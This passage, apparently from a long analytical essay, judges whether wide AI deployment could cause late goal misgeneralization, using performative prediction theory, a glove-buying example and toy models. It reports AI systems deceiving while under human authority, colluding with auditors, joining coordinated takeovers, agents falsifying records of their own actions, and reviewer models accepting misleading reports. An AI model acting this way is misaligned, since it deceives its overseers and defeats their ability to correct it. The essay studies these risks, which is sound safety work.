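One objection is that the agent hadn't yet learned that a bare board stays bare, which would be ignorance and not a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues would presumably answer that it could already fell trees at a given speed, so it needed only to slow down. But it took a long time to learn when to slow down, which makes this a less clear example than the monsters. The example also differs from the glove story because the agent itself was changing, more like a product that its developer keeps improving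 than a fixed product in a changing market.

The recovery is less reassuring than it looks. The agent could learn from its mistake only because trees occasionally grew back, and it had 256 worlds in which this could happen. Even if all of them were bare, a tree would reappear in one of them about every 4,000 steps. There is only one glove market, and if the clerks who knew how to buy gloves have retired, their expertise may not return.

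### A forecast that moves the price

Neither gridworld includes people who change their behaviour because the agent exists, yet most of the change in a market would come from such reactions. The theory of performative prediction covers them. In its standard example, a bank's model predicts that an applicant will probably default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

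*Performative Prediction* calls the rule that links a model's parameters θ to the data it meets in use, D(θ), the distribution map. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Changing a model's parameters θ changes both its predictions and the data it encounters, so a model can be best in two senses. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own deployment would produce.

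Retraining means choosing, at each round, the model that does best on the data produced by the previous one. Whether this settles down depends on three numbers:

- ε is the sensitivity of the world to the model. If the parameters change by some distance, the distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. The measure of movement is the smallest average distance one has to shift the cases to turn one distribution into the other.
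- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. The slope, taken with respect to θ, changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or in the case.
- γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A larger γ ties the best model down more firmly.

(The ε and β here have nothing to do with the training margin ε and the deployment share β in the minimax-regret paper.)

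Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than one and retraining converges to a single stable model. Otherwise, retraining may never converge.

Suppose a company publishes a forecast θ of the average price of a box of gloves. Sellers look at the forecast when they set their prices, and the average price becomes 10 + εθ dollars. If the loss is the squared error, (z − θ)², then β and γ both equal 2, so the threshold for ε is 1. Each retraining sets the forecast to the latest average price.

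| Sensitivity | First forecast | After one retraining | After two | After three | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | Approaches 20 |
| ε = 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | Grows without limit |

In the first row, each retraining halves the distance to 20. That value is stable because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. In the second row, sellers overreact to every forecast, and each increase is 20% larger than the last.

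Retraining can also go back and forth forever. *Performative Prediction* includes an example in which a high forecast makes the outcome zero and a low forecast makes it one, so the retrained model is always wrong. The navigation app could cycle the same way if it sent everyone down the country road, retrained on data showing a jam, sent nobody, and then retrained on data showing a clear road.

Retraining can converge on a bad outcome. At 20 dollars, the glove forecast is right on average and retraining would not change it, but hospitals are paying twice what they would have paid if sellers had ignored it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a more serious example. If a hospital model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the prediction. The paper contrasts this with a model that predicts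 which patients will have to return to hospital. If staff give those patients extra care and keep them well, the model looks inaccurate because its predictions helped prevent the readmissions. A model's accuracy after deployment is therefore poor evidence of whether it is serving its intended purpose.

The basic theory also leaves out two features that matter to the late scenario. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the world it describes has no memory and reacts to each model as if that model were the first one deployed. The theory therefore can't represent lasting changes, such as a felled forest or an abolished profession. It also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. In the glove story, however, the system stays the same while the market changes because more and more hospitals are using it. Researchers have extended the theory to worlds with memory,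 and a recent extension offers a way to represent growing use.

### When part of the world ignores the model

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine deployment-induced shift with outside shift. At time t, the data come from the mixture

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

where P_t is a distribution that the model does not affect and α_t, between 0 and 1, is its weight. (This α is not the share of distinguishing situations in training.) In their simulation of credit scoring, P_t represents borrowers who don't adjust to the scoring model, so one can also read 1 − α_t as the share of people who react to it.

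The unresponsive part makes retraining more stable because it reduces the factor εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. In the example with ε = 1.2, the sellers' overreactions made the forecast grow without limit. If half of them ignore the forecast and charge 10 dollars on average, the overall average price is 10 + 0.6θ. Retraining then gives forecasts of 16, 19.6 and 21.8 dollars, which approach 25. If 80% of sellers react, the price still settles, but at 250 dollars. If more than five-sixths react, it never settles. Real markets are more complicated, but the example shows how a moderate increase in use can have a disproportionately large effect.

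Outside shift helps retraining only if it stays fixed. Retraining uses data from the previous round, so it lags behind a moving target. Lee and Zrnic prove that its total excess loss is at most proportional to how far from the target it starts plus how far the target moves. The results of their simulation, based on the credit records of 30,000 people, are consistent with this. When the outside part changed at random, retraining did better the faster that part lost its weight, but when the outside part was fixed, retraining did better if that part kept its weight.

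This mixture also makes causes hard to identify when judging a scenario. If glove prices rise after hospitals adopt AI buyers, the cause may be the sellers' reaction, higher rubber prices, or both. A scenario writer who points to a market that changed after AI systems entered it still has to show that the systems caused the change.

### Systems that gain from changing people

When the stable and optimal models differ, a model can lower its loss by influencing the data. *Performative Prediction* illustrates this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose one kind of coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.25θ and the model forecasts 0.5 + θ, where θ is the model's parameter. A second kind of coin is the same with heads and tails swapped. For the first kind, the stable model forecasts a 63.3% chance of heads, which matches the true chance. The optimal model forecasts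 70% when the true chance is 65%, but its average loss is lower (0.230 against 0.232) because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, their term for deployment-induced shift, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning method will take such an opportunity. Their main example is a news service that developers score on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The service can improve its score by learning what users like, but also by changing what they like or driving away users who are hard to predict. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner behaves as though it were not there, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it given enough training.

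The researchers devised two very simple tests. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step, which makes it easier to predict. In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a whole point in the next round. They set the agent to count only the current round, so it ought to defect every time.

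Learners trained the ordinary way passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed the tests. The scoring method had not changed, but the outer loop favoured learners whose earlier sacrifices had made their own surroundings easier, even though the inner training took no account of such benefits. Q-learning, a standard method, failed the dilemma test in three of five runs even without an outer loop.

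The simulated news service gave similar results. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further. Only learners with accuracy above 60% showed the extra drift, which suggests that a system may need to be fairly competent before it exploits such an incentive. Krueger and colleagues had built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so their finding is that the choice of training method increased it.

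They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that another learner benefits from any sacrifice it makes. This almost eliminated the problem in the two tests but did not work well for the news service.

Krueger and colleagues classify this as a problem of specification, because the score rewards accuracy however the system achieves it. More training with the same score would reinforce the behaviour, so it is not goal misgeneralization. The glove buyer's market changes without such an incentive, because the sellers change it for their own reasons. But a system can have both a proxy goal and a score that improves when its surroundings change, and one would then expect it to cause more change than its number of users alone would.

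### Portfolio insurance in 1987

Portfolio insurance shows what can happen when many people adopt a strategy that worked for a few. It was meant to let large investors gain from a rising stock market while limiting their losses in a falling one. Computer models calculated how much of a portfolio to keep in shares at each price level, with less in shares as prices fell (Carlson, 2006, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*). Most providers traded index futures, which are contracts tied to the value of a share index, because this was cheaper than trading the shares themselves. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein of the University of California, Berkeley, developed one of the most widely used versions. If a client wanted protection against a 5% fall, for example, the computer ordered the sale of a huge quantity of futures when the market approached that point, as fast as possible and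 at virtually any price (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

Portfolio insurance, which involves selling stocks as prices fall, can work for a single investor because the market absorbs the sale without moving much. If many investors do it, their sales push prices down, and the lower prices trigger more sales. The strategy spread quickly in the mid-1980s. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, found six references to it in a database of business periodicals for 1985 and 41 for 1986. On 12 October 1987, the Wall Street Journal reported concerns that in a falling market the strategy "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

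By the end of that week, the S&P 500 index had fallen by more than 9%, and the insurers had sold less than their models required. Other institutions expected the remaining sales and tried to sell first. On Monday 19 October, the index fell by about 20% and S&P 500 futures fell by 29%.

People still disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. The Brady Commission, a presidential task force, gave it a leading role. It estimated that on the Monday, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, which was over 40% of futures volume excluding trades by exchange members known as locals. The Securities and Exchange Commission called strategies of this kind a significant factor but not the sole cause. Carlson also discusses demands for extra collateral, which drained money from the market, and trading systems that could not cope with the volume.

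Shiller was more sceptical. He pointed out that investors had sold to cut their losses long before anyone did it by computer, so those who bought portfolio insurance might have sold anyway. In his survey just after the crash, 10.2% of institutional investors had some policy of this kind, but only 5.5% used portfolio insurance. He put more weight on the public mood. About half of the institutional investors said they had been thinking or talking about 1929 in the days before the crash. He accepted that the cascade might be one important factor, and the sales figures support that, but they can't show how far prices would have fallen if nobody had used the strategy.

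This precedent fits the third claim only in part. If the Brady Commission was broadly right, it is good evidence that wide use of an automated strategy can change the market the strategy depends on. It also offers an analogy for the separation of goals, because "sell as prices fall" was a good way to limit losses when few investors did it but made losses worse when many did it at once. However, it was not goal misgeneralization, because people had written the rule and no system had learned it from correct feedback. The strategy also remained only partly competent. The computers continued to produce orders, but many quoted share prices were out of date that morning, and reports of completed trades arrived more than an hour late.

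The warning of 12 October meets the standard proposed earlier for scenario writers because it described the mechanism before the failure happened. Such warnings are therefore possible, at least when people know what rule the machines are following. People may not know the rule when it is a learned proxy.

### Which way the change points

The theory and the precedent establish that use can change the data. Goal misgeneralization also requires that the change separate the intended goal from the proxy and that the system's abilities survive it, and neither has been shown. The sensitivity ε can't establish that the goal and the proxy separate, because it limits how far the data move but doesn't specify the direction.

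Suppose two sellers both have a list price of 10 dollars a box. One charges hospitals 9 dollars, a discount of 10%, and the other charges 8, a discount of 20%. The hospital group wants the lowest price and its system picks the biggest discount, so both goals favour the second seller. If every price rises by half, the data shift a lot, but the discounts and the choice of seller stay the same. Suppose instead that only the first seller's list price changes, from 10 dollars to 12, while it still charges 9. Its discount is now 25%, so the system buys from it and pays a dollar more per box than it needs to. This change in the data is much smaller than the first, but it makes the two goals favour different sellers.

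Fybish and Susnjak distinguish two kinds of shift that could have this effect. In a covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same. If the few sellers who always padded their list prices start winning most of the orders, the rare distinguishing situation becomes common. In a concept shift, the relationship changes, as when an honest seller starts padding its list prices and its discounts no longer indicate what they used to. Either kind of shift could also leave the proxy harmless.

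In some markets, there is reason to expect change in the harmful direction. Lee and Zrnic assume that borrowers change each feature they can control in proportion to its weight in the scoring model, which would move the data towards whatever the model rewards. Suppliers will offer bigger discounts to a purchasing system that rewards discounts, whereas a system that rewards low final prices will start a price war, which is what the hospitals want. So when people stand to gain from a system's decisions, their reactions target the proxy in particular. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention a model that predicts a student's success from the number of books at home. A family responds by buying more books, which raises the predicted success whether or not anyone reads them.

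The argument has limits. The credit simulation in *Performative Prediction* assumes that borrowers who change their features to look better are no less likely to default, which builds the gap between score and reality into the simulation. Real borrowers who pay off a debt to improve their score may become less likely to default. Padding may also fail if a rival can easily win customers by advertising its final prices. The argument does not apply where nobody is trying to influence the system. The drivers who jammed the country road were only trying to get home, so their reactions were not especially likely to expose a wrong goal in the app.

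The second missing step, that the system remains competent, also looks more plausible when people are exploiting the system. A seller who pads its list prices wants the order to go through, so it has good reason to keep its catalogue readable and its contracts in the usual form, and the purchasing system keeps working as well as before. Nobody has a similar interest in keeping a system competent through a general upheaval like the crash of 1987. The third claim is therefore easiest to believe for systems that choose between parties who want something from them, such as suppliers, borrowers or job applicants.

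This is still an argument from incentives, with little measurement behind it. Shah and colleagues suggested estimating what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to goal misgeneralization when they vary at test time. For the third claim, the most useful version of that experiment would vary only the features that wide use is likely to change.

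## Judging whether the decisive change would come late

Sellers may have good reason to exploit a system that chases discounts, but we can't infer from that when they will start. The fourth claim is that the change separating the proxy from the intended goal comes only after early deployment. Writers on AI takeover have given several reasons to expect trouble late. Most had deceptive or badly rewarded systems in mind, so we need to check whether each reason also applies to a system that pursues its proxy openly.

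### A world that few people understand

In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), Christiano described the route to catastrophe he considered most likely. In this scenario, AI systems spread very widely before anything bad happens. They design and run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, handle complicated lawsuits and make most trades. Very few people understand the most important areas of activity, and AI systems do most of the work of catching other AI systems that misbehave.

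In this picture, trouble comes late partly because the world takes time to change, and partly because people who put an AI system to work today usually have to understand the job quite well, so they can check the results. Christiano expected people to need this understanding less over time, because AI could also take over the work of studying a field and applying AI to it. People would then judge a system's decisions mostly by their outcomes.

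For the glove buyer, a change in checking may matter more than a change in the market. A clerk who knows what gloves cost can cancel bad orders, which keeps the hospital's record good even though the system has the wrong goal. After the clerk leaves, the same orders go through, so harm could rise late even if sellers do nothing new. But the cancelled orders can also reveal the fault early. If the clerk cancels one order in fifty because of a padded list price, the hospital can find the fault before it loses much money, as long as someone looks at why the clerk keeps cancelling orders.

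When an audience member questioned the importance of human understanding, Christiano granted that most people already rely on things they don't understand. He said he couldn't explain what goes on in an Amazon warehouse. He also thought that even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could take over but wouldn't try. So errors are harder to notice in a world run largely by machines, but that alone doesn't cause them.

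In the talk, the errors come from systems that want control, either to secure high rewards or for some other goal. As in Part II of *What failure looks like*, they behave well until they could take control together. Each then has reason to join a takeover if it expects the others to, much as in a human revolt. That would make the change late and sudden. A discount seeker has no such reason to wait, because it can pursue discounts whatever other systems do.

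Christiano also thought that if these problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance, along with some strange behaviour in ordinary use. How local the first failures were would depend on what goals the systems had picked up. A system whose goals favoured controlling its own computer for 30 seconds would do so at the first opportunity, and people could learn from it. The glove buyer is more like that system than like one that conspires.

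### New options

A system might also go wrong late because it has gained new abilities. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an encyclopedia article setting out the views of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the problem using two barrels. Drawing samples from one barrel gives statistical guarantees about later draws from that barrel, but none about draws from the other. A weak system under test and a powerful one in the world are like two different barrels. They may still be alike, so a pessimist has to give specific reasons for expecting them to differ.

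One of Yudkowsky's reasons is "more possibilities, more problems". Suppose a system in effect maximizes U, and V measures how good the result is for people, with V set to zero for a world in which nobody runs the system. The policy with the highest U has a positive V when the system chooses from a narrow range of policies, but a negative V when it chooses from a wider range, even though the system's goal is the same.

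Suppose a clerk would pay 8.50 dollars for a box of gloves. The purchasing system at first chooses from a catalogue, where the biggest discount is 20% off a list price of 10 dollars, so it pays 8 dollars and saves the hospital 50 cents. Once the hospital lets it negotiate, the system asks a seller to raise the list price to 18 dollars and take off half. The discount is now 50%, but the hospital pays 9 dollars, 50 cents more than the clerk would have. This can happen without any seller thinking of the trick or any other hospital owning such a system.

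Yudkowsky also describes what he calls Goodhart's curse. If U is an imperfect estimate of V, choosing the option with the highest U favours options that U overrates, and the overrating grows with the number of options. But the true value of the chosen option can still improve. Suppose the options' true values and the errors in U are independent and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, U overrates the best-looking of ten options by about 1.1 and the best-looking of a thousand by about 2.3. The true value of the chosen option rises by the same amount, because true value and error contribute equally to its high U on average. Extra options do harm only if some errors can grow much larger than the differences in true value, which is possible if the system can influence the list price.

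New options can also arrive early. The hospital could let the system negotiate in its first month. In Yudkowsky's fable about an AI that maximizes smiles, the first trouble comes fairly early, when the system learns to produce smiles by using robots to tickle people. Its programmers notice and block that behaviour. The later disaster happens because their fix was too narrow and the AI has learned to hide its next idea from them, so the story is about deception.

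The argument is also about a system that becomes smarter or gains more powers, while in the glove scenario the market changes. Someone who uses his argument to support a scenario of deployment-induced shift has to show that wide use creates the new options. This could happen, for instance, if hospitals gave their systems more authority because other hospitals had done so without trouble.

### Good conduct under human authority

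In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that how AI systems behave while people can still modify or shut them down may be poor evidence of how they would behave if they could take control for good. He compares this to King Lear, who learns what his two flattering daughters think of him only after giving them his kingdom. Karnofsky calls the AI systems' change in circumstances arguably the most inconvenient distribution shift possible, since they might change their behaviour precisely because they could now take control.

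He compares it with the scandal at Volkswagen, whose cars used their full emissions controls only in laboratory tests and emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. He guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on real roads and working out how the cheating device operated. Nobody can safely test for an AI takeover under real conditions, and researchers may not understand a system's inner workings well enough to find a similar mechanism in it.

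Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Context disaster*. Suppose someone is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let them steal ten billion from you if they were a con man. You can't reassure yourself on Tuesday by asking for five-dollar bills, because an altruist and a con man would both hand over the bills. The likelihood ratio is about 1 to 1, so the test shouldn't change your opinion.

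That reasoning depends on the con man knowing what you want to see. The glove buyer isn't trying to impress anyone, so a small test can be informative if it includes the right situation. The hard part is thinking of that situation, which here is an order with a padded list price. Suppose a discount seeker would overpay on 90% of such orders in a test, while a system seeking the lowest price would overpay on 5%, through ordinary mistakes. A single overpayment then multiplies the odds that the system is a discount seeker by 18.

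Power also comes in degrees, so a hospital can let its system buy gloves unchecked for a month, then audit every order. The audit wouldn't show what the system would do if it controlled the whole economy, but a system that seeks discounts could overpay with far less power, and the audit could catch that. So the King Lear problem is a strong reason to expect a late change from a deceptive system, but a weak reason to expect one from a system with an ordinary proxy goal.

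Karnofsky raised two other difficulties that affect the timing. The first was that AI systems at the time were hardly capable of the deception that researchers wanted to study, which he compared to studying human medicine on laboratory mice. He expected this problem to be temporary, and it has evidently eased, since some agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The second was that a world with huge numbers of human-like AI systems could become so strange and fast-moving that earlier experience is a poor guide to it. That is a fair point, but it makes every prediction about such a world less reliable, including the prediction that trouble will come late.

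### Planning before alignment

Clarke and Martin, who compared many of the takeover scenarios, suggested that an AI system's ability to plan far ahead might generalize more readily than its good behaviour. Their example was the factory in Christiano's 2021 story that colludes with its auditors and gets caught. If the factory and auditing AIs could plan further ahead, they would predict that people would probably discover the fraud, and neither would attempt it until it was much more powerful. Developers would then have few small accidents to learn from. They would also find it hard to check for this problem, because observing how a system behaves over years takes years.

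This reason holds only if systems become far-sighted before the first accidents. Clarke and Martin themselves noted that companies have an incentive to deploy systems as soon as the systems are profitable, which may well be before they can foresee that an accident would get them shut down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were very good at hacking but did not wait for a better opportunity.

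A version without deception seems more promising. Suppose every purchase in the training data was finished within three months, and the hospital then gives the system a five-year contract to manage. The system bargains so hard that all but one of the glove makers close, and in the fourth year the remaining one doubles its prices. The system's bargaining skill carried over to the longer task, but training never taught it to keep competing suppliers in business. People can't detect this failure from prices before the fourth year, though they might notice the glove makers closing.

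Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on which costs the hospital counts when it evaluates purchases. If it counts only the first three months of costs, further training would reward the same behaviour, and the problem is the objective. If it counts all later costs, but no purchase in training had any, then the feedback was correct and the system learned the wrong goal from it. The same thing happened to the agents trained on short episodes in Monster Gridworld.

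### The selection effect

Scenarios also tend to put the failure late because a writer describing a catastrophe needs a failure that nobody fixed in time, and people usually fix failures that appear early. Clarke and Martin observed that in a slow scenario the systems can't be so obviously dangerous that people notice early on, yet they must still be misaligned later. The writer also has to explain why so many organizations keep deploying them for years. A writer would have to meet these requirements whether or not real failures tended to come late.

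The effect can be large. Suppose 100 systems have proxy goals, and half start to cause harm early and half late. If people correct 95% of the early cases in time but only 50% of the late ones, there will be 2.5 early catastrophes and 25 late ones. Late cases would then make up half of the failures but about 91% of the catastrophes.

Someone can reasonably use the 91% to decide which catastrophes to prepare for, but should use the 50% to estimate the probability of the fourth claim. The fifth claim, that correction fails or comes too late, already accounts for the difference in how often people succeed at correction, so using 91% for the fourth claim and then multiplying by the probability that correction fails would count that difference twice. The fact that published scenarios place failure late is therefore almost no evidence about when real proxies would start to do harm.

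### A toy model

A simple model illustrates how wide use of AI systems could produce a late change without any planning by the systems. Its numbers aren't estimates.

Suppose that each purchase involves a buyer, a seller and an auditor, and that the proxy does harm only if all three are AI systems. A human buyer would compare final prices, a human seller wouldn't think to exploit the software, and a human auditor would query the bill. If AI systems independently fill a share s of all roles, then all three parties are AI systems in a share s³ of purchases, and these purchases are the distinguishing situations. The table also includes a variant in which one purchase in ten takes place on a platform where either all three parties are AI systems or none are.

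| Share of roles filled by AI | Distinguishing share, independent | Cases a day in a million purchases | Distinguishing share with platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 125,000 | 16.3% |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 729,000 | 74.6% |

The independent version supports the fourth claim. Between the first row and the second, the number of roles filled by AI grows fivefold, while the number of distinguishing situations grows 125-fold. If s rose steadily from zero to 0.9 over nine years, only about 6% of these situations would occur in the first half of that period, and 50% in the last year and a half.

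But with a million purchases a day, there would still be about 91,000 early cases in the first year. So the first evidence can appear early even if most of the harm comes late. Whether anyone notices depends on what each case looks like. People might miss 1,000 orders a day that each cost a few dollars too much, but a hospital would notice a power cut.

The platforms make distinguishing situations even more common in the early period. When AI systems fill only a tenth of the roles, the variant has about eleven times as many of these situations as the independent version, but when they fill nine tenths, the two barely differ. AI systems may well cluster like this, because firms that automate their buying will find it easier to deal with suppliers that have automated their selling. The decisive change is more likely to come late if early adopters are scattered among human partners.

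The cube also depends on needing three AI parties. If a single AI buyer were enough for the goals to separate, the distinguishing share would just be s, and harm would grow in proportion to use. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related objection to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that people who hire others to act for them always lose something, because the agents partly serve themselves. He finds it plausible that these losses grow roughly in line with the activity, so that doing twice as much through AI would roughly double both the gains and the losses. On that view, there is no reason to expect people to become worse off overall at some point. To answer the objection, a scenario writer has to explain why harm would grow faster than use, and interaction between AI systems is one possible reason.

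The toy model also assumes that sellers' behaviour doesn't depend on s, but real sellers would respond to it. Suppose two sellers each pay 8 dollars to make a box of gloves, charge 9, and get half of all orders. One of them considers padding its list price and charging 10. It would then win every order from AI buyers and lose every order from clerks. Averaged over all orders in the market, honest pricing earns it 50 cents per order, and padding earns it 2 dollars times the share of orders placed by AI buyers. Padding is more profitable once that share passes 25%.

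This makes the change sudden as well as fairly late, since nothing happens at 24%. But this conclusion holds only if the seller must show everyone the same prices. A seller that can show AI buyers a separate catalogue from the one clerks see loses nothing by padding it, and can start as soon as the first hospital installs a system. Anyone judging whether a market will change late should therefore check whether the people who would exploit an AI system can tell it apart from a human customer.

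Retraining could also end the harm before it peaks. In the maze games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training began to produce the intended goal when between 1% and 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the independent version of the toy model, the distinguishing share passes 1% when AI systems fill about 22% of roles and 10% when they fill about 46%. There is little reason to expect the same thresholds in a purchasing system. Still, a developer who kept retraining on recent, accurately scored purchases might remove the proxy halfway through the transition without ever knowing about it.

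### How fast AI would spread

How long all this takes depends on how fast s grows. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for slow growth. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and organizations change how they work, and that it is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories to suit electric power.

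The case for rapid change starts from the possibility that AI will do much of the work of spreading AI. People had to redesign factories for electricity, but an AI system might study how a hospital buys gloves and then set up software to do it. Christiano described this automation of deployment. He also pointed out how quickly repeated doubling adds up. At one doubling a year, economic impact would grow a thousandfold, from billions of dollars to trillions, in about ten years. Karnofsky adds that once AI systems have roughly human abilities, companies might rush to copy them and put the copies to work on many things, including research into making AI faster, cheaper and more capable.

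Both sides could be right about different parts of the economy. A new firm with no clerks and no old software can automate its purchasing much faster than a public hospital with procurement rules. AI systems would then fill most roles in some markets but few in the economy as a whole. This clustering, which also appears in the toy model, makes an early failure somewhere more likely.

Neither view fully supports the late scenario, which requires both a long period of good service and a failure that people can't stop. If adoption is slow, the good service lasts longer, but people also have more time to find the fault. In the independent model, ten years at s = 0.1 would produce 3.65 million distinguishing situations. If adoption is very fast, people have little time to respond, but the failure comes after hardly any years of good service. Christiano commented on the same trade-off in his 2021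 story. He guessed that going from a slightly strange world to a radically transformed one would take somewhere between 3 and 30 years, and thought the story would be much scarier if change were much faster and significantly less scary if it were much slower. The late scenario works best if adoption is slow at first and then speeds up sharply.

Common measures of adoption can mislead anyone applying the model. A survey of how many firms use AI counts a company that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot the same as one that has handed over its purchasing. If half of all firms used AI, but each let it fill only a tenth of its roles, s would be 0.05. The distinguishing share would then be about 0.01%, but using the survey figure as s would give 12.5%. A better measure would be the share of transactions in which no person on any side looks at the terms before payment.

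### The laboratory might change first

The first environment that AI transforms may be an AI laboratory rather than a market. A laboratory has fewer obstacles to adopting AI than a hospital does. Its staff already understand the systems, it needs nobody's permission to try a new model on its own code, and much of its work happens on computers, where programs can test the results. One copy of a model can write code, a second can review it, and a third can grade the outcome. A laboratory could therefore reach the last row of the table while the rest of the economy is still in the first.

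Two cases already suggest what such an environment is like. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test dealt mainly with one another, and the copies of Opus 4.6 that Greenblatt used as reviewers often accepted other copies' misleading reports. Poor feedback probably explains both cases better than goal misgeneralization does, but they are still evidence that AI systems can fill several of the roles in one place while the general economy has hardly changed.

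Knowing what share of its research a laboratory has handed over to AI models would help in judging how far this has gone. Any figure would have to come from the laboratory, which sells the models and decides what counts as handing work over, so someone outside the company would need to check it. A useful figure would also separate experiments that a model proposes and a researcher approves from those that a model runs and reports to another model, because only the second kind removes the person who might have noticed a problem.

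If the laboratory changes first, the fourth claim becomes harder to defend as a claim about the economy, because the decisive change could come years before most hospitals have bought a purchasing system. Some of the people best able to recognize the failure would be close by, which should help. But the AI systems in a laboratory also help to build the next ones. A research model might learn to aim for passing tests because working code and passing tests always went together in its training. If it then wrote the tests for its successor, its fault could reach every customer at once, in a product that seemed new.

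Trouble in the laboratory wouldn't necessarily reveal the faults that matter elsewhere, though. Glove sellers don't compete for orders from research models, so a laboratory could run AI systems for years without encountering a padded list price. Its staff might solve every problem they met in their own work and still release a purchasing system that chases discounts. How late that system fails depends on when the sellers in its own market learn that it favors discounts.

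## Judging whether the failure would be noticed and corrected in time

Sellers can exploit a purchasing system only until someone corrects it, so the fifth claim is that correction fails or comes too late. To correct the system, someone has to see a sign of trouble, trace it to the right cause and find a fix that works beyond the cases that prompted it. They also need enough time and the people in charge must be willing to act. A change caused by wide use of the system can interfere with all of this.

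### What a correction needs

Overpayment is hard to notice when it affects all hospitals together, because no hospital can compare its prices with those of another that pays less. A hospital group can create its own comparison by leaving a random 1% of its orders to clerks. Suppose it places 100,000 orders a year, and prices vary around a fair price with a standard deviation of 30%. The average over the clerks' 1,000 orders then has a standard error of about 1%, so a 5% gap between the clerks and the system would be easy to detect. But the clerks buy in the same market, so if padding has driven out the honest sellers, the clerks will overpay too and the gap will understate the harm.

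Diagnosis is difficult because the world changes for other reasons at the same time. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI email assistant on 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox. Unsafe replies, such as leaks of private information, accumulated as the assistant stored more in memory. But they also accumulated for a version without memory, because the mail itself was becoming more frequent and more sensitive. The researchers separated the two causes by testing a fixed set of requests against saved copies of the memory. A hospital could likewise give its system the same set of old orders every month. If the system still handles them well while the bills rise, the market has probably changed.

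A fix may also be too narrow. When Mishra and colleagues retrained a model that had learned to pick option A, it improved at maths but still usually chose A when asked to recommend a career. Similarly, if a hospital blocks every seller known to pad its prices, the next seller can still inflate a delivery fee and then waive it. The developer should therefore test a fix on tricks that nobody has tried yet.

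Whether people have the time and will to correct a failure depends partly on what they have given up. A hospital that still employs clerks can switch its system off for a month while the developer repairs it. Without clerks, the hospital would run out of gloves, so managers have a strong reason to tolerate the overpayment. Competition also discourages people from switching systems off. *What failure looks like* suggests that some states may slow their use of AI, but that they will then rapidly fall behind economically and militarily.

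### Fixes that work until they don't

Sammy Martin, who devised the Automated War scenario, uses "hackability" to mean the extent to which case-by-case fixes can keep AI systems behaving as intended. He argues that it has a U-shaped effect on outcomes. If fixes always work, people can correct the systems as they go. If fixes never work, repeated accidents may persuade people to slow down. The most dangerous case is in between, where fixes work on weaker systems, so people grow confident and hand over more decisions until the systems become too capable for such fixes. The argument applies only to slow scenarios, since a system that takes over within weeks leaves no time for repairs.

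A toy model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose people deploy AI systems and encounter ten small faults, followed by one that will be catastrophic unless fixed. Each fix has the same chance of working, and people stop deploying the systems if enough of the first ten fixes fail. The table gives the chance of catastrophe.

| Chance that a fix works | People stop after 3 failed fixes | People stop after 8 failed fixes | People never stop |
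|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | Under 0.1% | 26% | 80% |
| 50% | 3% | 47% | 50% |
| 80% | 14% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As Martin argues, fixes of middling reliability are the most dangerous if people stop readily, but if people never stop, better fixes always reduce the risk. His own middle case is riskier than any of these rows because he expects fixes to fail more often as systems become more capable. If early fixes work 90% of the time and the last one always fails, the chance of catastrophe is 93% even if people stop after three failures.

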